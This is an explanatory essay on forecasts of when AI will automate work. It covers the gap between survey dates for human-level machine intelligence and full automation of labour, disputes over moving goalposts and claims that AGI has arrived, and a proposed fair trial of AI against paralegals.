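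Thinking of the hardest job is different from thinking of rare tasks. Truck driving is full of rare situations, yet in 2016 researchers expected machines to be able to do it within about ten years, sooner than any other occupation on the list. If questions about occupations had made them think of rare tasks, their date for truck driving should have been much later. The 2022 and 2023 surveys gave later dates for truck driving than the 2016 survey, perhaps because researchers had seen driverless cars struggle in the meantime.

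Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction about adoption and estimated when employers would have automated every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, contains the same mistake. It describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey's wording rules out. Language models drafted most of the report, but its human fact-checkers also missed the error. This mistake is a poor explanation for the whole gap, however, because respondents would have to expect employers to ignore better and cheaper machines for most of a century while also expecting trucking companies to replace their drivers in about ten years.

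Others may believe that some jobs, such as priest or head of government, will always need a person. The survey told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, but that may have been difficult for anyone who had just named one of these jobs as the last to be automated. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that one large group put the chance of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 near zero and another put it near 100 per cent. Opinion about HLMI was never so divided. The split over FAOL offers some support for the idea that some people think certain jobs will always need a person, but people who thought a few jobs were extremely hard to automate would also have given a chance near zero.

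The missing instruction to disregard disruption probably matters least. It could explain the gap only if a great many researchers expected a catastrophe to hold up science for decades, and allowed for it in their forecasts unless told not to.

The gap is therefore weak evidence for the long-tail argument, which predicts a long wait between AI doing *most* tasks and AI doing all of them. HLMI and FAOL both include every rare task, so somebody who expects a long tail should give a late date for both. The gap would support the argument only if people answering about HLMI had forgotten the rare tasks and people answering about FAOL had remembered them, and the answers about truck drivers suggest otherwise.

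AI Impacts could test whether the gap comes from the wording of the questions or from people forgetting rare tasks. It could ask one group about full automation of labor without mentioning any occupations, and ask another to name the hardest task they can think of before answering about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If the gap disappeared, the prompts would be the cause. A third group could list ten rare tasks from their own work before answering about HLMI. If their dates were much later than other people's, that would show that people forget rare tasks when they make forecasts.

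### How large the gap really is

The 69-year gap also depends on comparing the dates for a 50 per cent chance. The researchers gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and FAOL the same chance by 2037, only ten years later. Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, which gives a slightly earlier 50 per cent date for FAOL, shows how the gap grows as the probability rises.

| Chance | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
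|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 20 years |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 63 years |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 733 years |

No one can usefully forecast as far ahead as 2843, and that date comes from the way AI Impacts combined the answers. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's three estimates and then averaged the curves, so people who considered FAOL almost impossible moved the later dates far into the future. The median estimate for a 50 per cent chance of FAOL was 70 years, but extreme answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is 50 years when calculated from the medians of the original answers.

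Even the 2116 date relies on extrapolation. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the chance of each milestone by certain years, and for FAOL the latest was 2073, 50 years away. Their median answer for that year was 10 per cent, and their probabilities for later years come from the fitted curves.

The other half of the respondents gave the number of years until a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance, and this change in question format alone had a large effect. Grace and colleagues found that a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 17 years away when people estimated years and 34 years away when they estimated chances. In 2016, people who estimated years put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 40 years away, but people asked for the chance in 40 years said 30 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists such inconsistency among the survey's most serious weaknesses. The FAOL forecasts are also less stable over time.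 They moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the HLMI forecasts moved 13 years earlier.

Adamczewski treats the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) as different ways of asking about the same event. He combines the answers into one forecast, with a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103. This avoids choosing whichever date suits an argument, and Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had received far more coverage than the FAOL date. But if the occupation questions distorted the FAOL answers, averaging removes only half of the distortion.

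In a third method, the survey asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own field had covered since they joined it. At the same pace, the median field would reach that level in 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI, compared with 93 for FAOL. But this estimate covers only the tasks that AI researchers study, which are unlikely to include rare ones such as a clerk's handling of flood-damaged receipts.

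### What forecasters expect now

These dates are three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "sooner than we thought".

The most recent large panel answered in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

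1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047. Because these dates assume that it happens before 2100, the experts' answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent) and a 50 per cent chance by around 2057.

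This panel may be too cautious. Its median expert also predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80 per cent of the time would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a good reason to expect earlier dates for abilities that can already be measured, but they are weaker evidence about the last rare tasks, for which forecasts have not yet been tested.

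People close to AI development expect much faster progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. This milestone covers only one occupation, whereas HLMI and FAOL cover all occupations.

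Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and American workers about their own jobs. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of the workers. Yet 39 per cent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by the same year. Workers may be more doubtful about their own jobs because they know of awkward tasks that outsiders overlook, as the long-tail argument would suggest. But many Americans also do physical work, for which an AI without a body would be of little use, however good it was at science.

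### How the threshold moves the date

Forecasts that sound alike are often about very different amounts of automation. Suppose AI can do half of an accounting clerk's work today, and the share it can't do halves every two years. A clerk does about 5,000 tasks a year.

| Milestone | Years from now |
|---|---|
| AI can do 90% of the work | 5 |
| AI can do 99% | 11 |
| AI can do 99.9% | 18 |
| One clerk has less than one leftover task a year | 23 |
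| 100,000 clerks together have less than one a year | 56 |

Progress never slows down in this example, but the date for "all of the work" can be 23 or 56 years away, depending on how many clerks the forecast covers. AI never reaches exactly 100 per cent, because repeatedly halving the remaining share never brings it to zero. Two people could agree about the future of AI and still give dates 45 years apart, if one reads "every task" as 99 per cent and the other takes "every occupation" to mean that no clerk anywhere has a leftover task. Some of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts could come from this kind of rounding.

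A forecast of when work will be automated, rather than when it could be, must also include the time employers take to adopt AI. If adoption took ten years, the wait for 90 per cent automation would triple, from about 5 years to 15, while the wait for the last task would grow by less than a fifth. Forecasts with higher thresholds therefore depend less on the speed of adoption and more on rare tasks.

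Forecasts about remote work leave out physical work. The 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil discussed automating 99 per cent of remote jobs, while HLMI and FAOL include plumbing and surgery. Leaving out physical work should bring the date forward, but it's hard to tell how much. In 2016, researchers expected machines to be able to replace surgeons 20 years before they could replace AI researchers, who can work from home.

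The definition of HLMI has changed as well. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by about 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts tightened the definition for its 2016 survey, partly because it feared people had read the old one as a fairly low level of ability. When it asked the question in the same form as the earlier survey, the median date was 2057. The two surveys asked different people, so the stricter definition may not be the only reason for the later date.

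| Forecast | What AI has to be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Anthropic staff, in Sacher and colleagues | 80% of their own current work | By 2030, for over half of them |
| Experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| HLMI, in Grace and colleagues | Every task, including physical ones | 2047 |
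| FAOL, in Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | 2116 |

The dates evidently depend on who answers as well as on the threshold. The expert panel gave a slightly later date for 90 per cent of non-physical tasks than the AI researchers gave for every task of any kind, even though the panel had a less strict requirement, answered two and a half years later and allowed AI to cost more than people. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did so in the 2023 dialogue when answering the same question.

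### Hilda, the last employee

100 per cent automation is a poor target for a forecast, as the example of a film studio illustrates. Suppose AI writes the scripts, creates the pictures and edits the films, and the studio has let everyone go except Hilda, who is unusually good at describing special effects to the AI and at spotting small changes that improve a script. The studio makes four films a year, each of which earns $50 million, and Hilda's changes raise those earnings by 0.1 per cent, or $200,000 a year. If she costs $100,000 a year, the studio keeps her, and its films are not fully automated.

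Better AI might not change this for a long time. If it lets the studio make 40 films a year, each earning as much as before, and Hilda still has time to look at them all, her work becomes worth $2 million. Even if the AI then improved so much that her changes added only a twentieth as much to each film, she would still be worth her salary. The law might also require the studio to have a human director who signs the accounts, even if that person does almost nothing else.

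Forecasting when films will be fully automated means forecasting when Hilda, the studio's last employee, will leave. That could depend on her salary, her retirement plans or company law. The studio might have cut its staff from 1,000 people to one many years earlier, which matters far more to film workers and is much better evidence of AI's progress. It would also be hard to know when AI became able to do Hilda's work, because the studio would have to make some films without her to find out.

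Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher by whether a company would rather have only AI researchers or only the best human ones, so a person who makes the AI's work slightly better doesn't delay the milestone. For films, a forecaster could ask when the human hours per film will fall to 10 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent of their 2025 level, and a studio could check the answers against its payroll. If the same people gave all three dates, the time between them would also show how long a tail they expect, which the gap between HLMI and FAOL can't.

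## When changing the test for human-level work is fair

Some changes to the test for human-level work are fair, because a test can turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a job can gain tasks that didn't exist when the test was written. But many people would accuse a sceptic who cited Hilda as proof that AI still can't make films of *moving the goalposts*, or changing the test for a claim after the result is known. Enthusiasts can do this too, by announcing success and then picking an easier test that AI has already passed.

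### The AI effect

Complaints about moving goalposts are nearly as old as AI research. In about 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Tesler points out in his *CV* that people usually misquote this as a remark about what counts as *artificial* intelligence. He was thinking of people who define humanity partly by its intelligence, and so decide that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence.

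The misquotation describes a change in what people call AI. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a Stanford study from 2016, calls this the "AI effect" or "odd paradox" and cites Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. Once people get used to a new technology, they stop thinking of it as AI, as happened with software that reads printed text.

None of this affects how much work machines do. If software reads a firm's invoices, the clerk no longer has to type them in, whatever anyone calls the software. The AI effect causes trouble when people take one achievement, such as winning at chess, as a sign that machines will soon do most other things.

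### What passing earlier tests predicted about work

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* credited Deep Blue with no more of a mind than a flowerpot, and concluded that chess, like arithmetic, doesn't require a mind. This is a clear example of the AI effect, but the doubts were reasonable as far as work was concerned, because Deep Blue could only play chess. Its victory didn't help predict when a computer would be able to recover a double payment. Even after computers became unbeatable at draughts and won the quiz show Jeopardy, American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* doubted that so many clever gadgets added up to a thinking machine.

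In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He predicted that by the end of the century people would talk about machines thinking without expecting anyone to object, according to *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, people chose it 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. But they chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o only 21 per cent. A test on which ELIZA does as well as a model that millions of people used at work is a poor guide to how well AI can do people's work. Later in 2025, the best AI system matched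 professionals on only 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Exams seem closer to office work, since employers use them to choose staff. OpenAI published scores for several models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and on AutomationBench, which tests them on professional work.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 41.4% |
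| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 17.4% |

The exam scores are within 4 points of each other, while the best AutomationBench score is more than twice the worst. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than Fable 5.1 on the exam but much worse on AutomationBench. Exam scores may have been more informative when models still got many questions wrong, and a model that failed the exam today would probably be bad at office work too. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) similarly argues that good results in such "closed worlds" are probably necessary but not sufficient evidence of AGI.

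Many AI tests also lack an agreed definition of what they measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 tests of language models. More than half used a disputed definition or none at all, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

### Replacing a test that predicted too little

Replacing a test is sensible if AI passes it and still can't do the work. ARC Prize has produced three generations of its puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra scores at least 95 per cent on all three. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It doesn't claim that Astra has this ability, and it is considering new tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself.

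ARC Prize announced when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, which is a defense against the charge of moving the goalposts. It also admitted that it had wrongly predicted AI would keep needing more actions than people to solve an unfamiliar game, since Astra needed fewer. But its position is weaker because it had earlier compared the games to real tasks.

The conditions of a test can change as well. Astra's near-perfect score depended on software that preserved its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games with only the notes it writes, so by that standard Astra has not passed. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch. Readers can't easily tell whether such changes correct a mistake or improve a result, which is a good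 reason to publish the conditions before anyone runs the model.

Replacing tests has become routine because, as Sarma and colleagues note, leading tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years. The practice is fair if the old result stays on the record and the designers of each new test commit to drawing some conclusion if AI passes it, since without that commitment they are only postponing the argument.

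### When the job itself gains tasks

After cash machines spread, bank tellers spent less time counting out money and more time advising customers and selling them loans and other products. A prediction that machines would take over most of a 1970 teller's tasks could have been right, even though banks kept employing tellers. Something similar has happened to Anthropic's engineers, who now spend much of their time directing and checking AI systems that could not write useful code a few years ago.

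Suppose AI can do 95 per cent of a job as it was in 2023. A fifth of the working time now goes to tasks that didn't exist then, and AI can do half of those. If the older tasks fill the rest of the time in the same proportions as before, AI can do

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

of the job as it is now. A forecaster who said in 2023 that AI would reach 95 per cent was right, and so is an employer who says that AI can do only 86 per cent of the work today. They are answering different questions. Kokotajlo avoided the confusion in his list of milestones, which referred to "the tasks of 2023".

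Rising standards have the same effect as new tasks. Software has automated much of visual-effects work, but studios have used it to make more and better shots, and the industry has not cut large numbers of artists. A studio would learn little about whom it needs now from a test that compares AI with visual effects from 1995.

The claim that a job has new tasks is easy to abuse, though. A sceptic might add tasks that people were already doing in 2023 but that nobody had written down. The omission may be an honest mistake, since task lists such as O\*NET's are so broad, but those tasks belong in the 2023 score. A log of what people did that year would show which tasks were new and which were just missing from the list.

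### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's own use of the term AGI shows how far a definition can move. In its charter, published in 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This became a practical problem when the company agreed with Microsoft that Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would end once it achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows what happened next:

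1. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under an agreement from the previous year, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.
2. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
3. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, which Willison takes to mean that the clause is dead.

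The profit test was a poor substitute for the charter's definition. A company could earn $100 billion from AI that does only a small part of the world's work. If competition kept prices low, it could also earn much less from AI that does most of that work.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI.

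Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman connected the new era with the model's ability to use a computer as a person would. He also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, although he had once expected one big moment. AGI may well arrive gradually, but using a computer well is much easier than outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Much of that work is physical, and even on office work Astra was far from passing every test. Brockman was therefore declaring success under a looser definition, though his remark was personal and hedged. Reporters can also make the definition stricter. Forlini says OpenAI's old requirement was *all* economically valuable work, but the charter says "most".

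Three days after the launch, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Huang's claim is impossible to check, and NVIDIA sells the chips that such models run on.

The consultancy Forrester has a better defence, because its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria that the firm published in August 2025, 13 months before it announced that Astra met them. Forrester didn't change its test, but the test was very easy to pass. The first of its four stages, "competent AGI", requires a system only to work effectively in one field under close supervision. A law firm would not consider a job automated if a lawyer still had to supervise the AI closely.

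Forrester in turn accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, because Marcus had helped write one definition of AGI and then argued from ten requirements he had named in a bet. The accusation would be fair if Marcus had chosen those requirements after seeing Astra's results, but Forrester gives no evidence that he did.

Marcus's earlier definition was probably the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each weighted at 10 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, with long-term memory a serious weakness. Equal weights make the total a poor measure of fitness for work. A system that scored perfectly on nine abilities but could not store memories would get 90 per cent, even though an accounting clerk who forgot every supplier overnight could not do the job.

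*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that leading definitions of AGI differ even in what they measure. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI measure how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks, while François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, measures how efficiently it learns something new. The same model can therefore count as AGI under one definition but not the other.

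| Definition | What the system has to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Work effectively in one field under close supervision | Astra meets it, in Forrester's judgement |
| ARC Prize | Acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person | Astra did so in unfamiliar games, with software that preserved its reasoning |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Match a typical skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | No public system had reached it by June 2026 |
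| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities | GPT-5 scored 57% |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and met Epoch's staff standard on no task |

One critic in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* concludes that no definition is stable enough to decide whether Astra is AGI. The critic is right about the term "AGI", but each row of the table is specific enough to argue about, so anyone who announces AGI could name the row they mean.

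### Whether anything could refute the long-tail argument

Critics of the long-tail argument can fairly ask what would ever prove it wrong. However much AI can do, somebody can name one more task that it can't. A job with 1,000 kinds of task has many to choose from, and broad tasks can be divided into narrower ones. No result could contradict the bare claim that people will always have something left to do, and the claim can't be used to estimate how long automation will take.

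But the argument is about how long automation will take, so the people who make it can commit to a rate. Suppose two forecasters agree on a list of the tasks in a job at the end of 2026, and agree that AI can do half of them, measured by working time. One expects the share that AI can't do to halve every four years, and the other expects it to halve every year.

| End of year | Share left if it halves every four years | Share left if it halves every year |
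|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 50% |
| 2028 | 35% | 13% |
| 2030 | 25% | 3% |
| 2034 | 13% | 0.2% |

The forecasts already differ widely for the end of 2028. If AI can do all but 10 per cent of the work by then, the forecaster who expected slow progress was wrong, even though the remaining 10 per cent may include hundreds of kinds of task.

The long-tail argument implies that progress will slow once mostly rare tasks are left. A slow rate alone would not prove that rare tasks are the cause, because AI might be improving slowly at everything. If the remaining share keeps halving at a steady rate, going from 90 to 99 per cent takes about 1.4 times as long as going from 50 to 90 per cent. So if the earlier stretch took four years, the later one should take a little under six. Someone who believes in a long tail should predict much longer, perhaps 12 years, and should give up the argument if it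 takes three.

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should change people's minds. They suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. The second trigger needs a tighter definition, because it is unclear whether research that AI leads but doesn't do alone counts as "substantially" automated. In August, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research but did none of it alone, so the company was about halfway to the trigger if such research counts and far from it if not.

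People who forecast that full automation is imminent need the same discipline. They can move the date back a year at a time, blame employers for being slow to adopt AI, or declare success under a looser definition. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked. The forecaster in the table who expects the remaining share to halve every year should expect about 6 per cent to remain at the end of 2029. That forecaster could agree now to concede if a trial then finds more than 20 per cent remaining, whatever employers have done in the meantime.

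Kokotajlo and Erdil settled only some of the terms of their bet about AI engineers. They set a date and described the work, but they didn't name a judge or specify how good the experiments had to be or how much help Kokotajlo could have, so they could still disagree about who won.

### A fair test for paralegals

OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, who compares the model's approach to that of "a discerning lawyer". A law firm wondering whether AI can do a paralegal's job would learn little from this, because the quotation gives no list of tasks, no error rate and no price. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to publish five things before the trial:

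1. **The tasks and their date.** Several firms log everything their paralegals do in 2026, including the rare tasks, and how long it takes. Each task counts in proportion to its share of working time.
2. **The standard and the judges.** Lawyers who don't know who did the work compare AI's results with those of paralegals. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning because people differ so much, so the researchers have to say which paralegals, for example ones with five years' experience.
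3. **The cost.** It includes setting up the system, running it and checking its work.
4. **The help.** The researchers decide how many minutes a lawyer may spend explaining or correcting each piece of work, and they count those minutes.
5. **The threshold.** They state the share of the work that AI has to do well enough, and the date by which it has to do it.

Suppose a trial produced the following results (the figures are invented). The last row combines 200 kinds of task, such as tracing a witness who has changed their name or replacing a lost original will.

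| Work in 2026 | Share of working time | AI's work good enough without help |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and summarising documents | 30% | 95% |
| Drafting routine letters and forms | 25% | 96% |
| Researching facts and law | 15% | 88% |
| Filing documents and tracking deadlines | 12% | 90% |
| Talking to clients and witnesses | 10% | 40% |
| Rare tasks | 8% | 45% |

AI does 84 per cent of the work well enough, weighted by working time. Suppose also that this share rises to 92 per cent if a lawyer may spend up to ten minutes on each piece of work, and that AI is reliable at 90 of the 200 rare kinds of task.

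| What "can do a paralegal's job" means | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the work, without help | 84% | Pass |
| At least 90% of the work, without help | 84% | Fail |
| At least 90% of the work, with ten minutes' help | 92% | Pass |
| At least 90% reliable at more than half of the kinds of task | 93 of 205 kinds | Fail |
| No person needed anywhere in the job | 16% of the work left | Fail |

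An enthusiast and a sceptic could each quote this trial accurately and give opposite answers. They could also disagree over cost, because AI that cost twice as much as a paralegal would be within the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit for AGI but too expensive to count as high-level machine intelligence.

A single average can also hide a serious weakness. In this example, AI gets one in ten filings or deadlines wrong, and a missed deadline can lose a case. If experienced paralegals get one in 500 wrong, no firm would let AI do this work unchecked, however well it drafts letters. The researchers should therefore set a separate standard for each task where failure would do great harm.

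Which threshold matters depends on who is using the result. A firm with ten paralegals might care most about the result with a lawyer's help, because it could perhaps manage with only two or three paralegals. A student deciding whether to train as a paralegal needs to know how fast the remaining 16 per cent is shrinking, so the researchers should repeat the trial every year with the 2026 list. They should also publish a separate score for the job as it is at the time of each trial, which might include checking that the cases cited in an opponent's AI-written documents exist.
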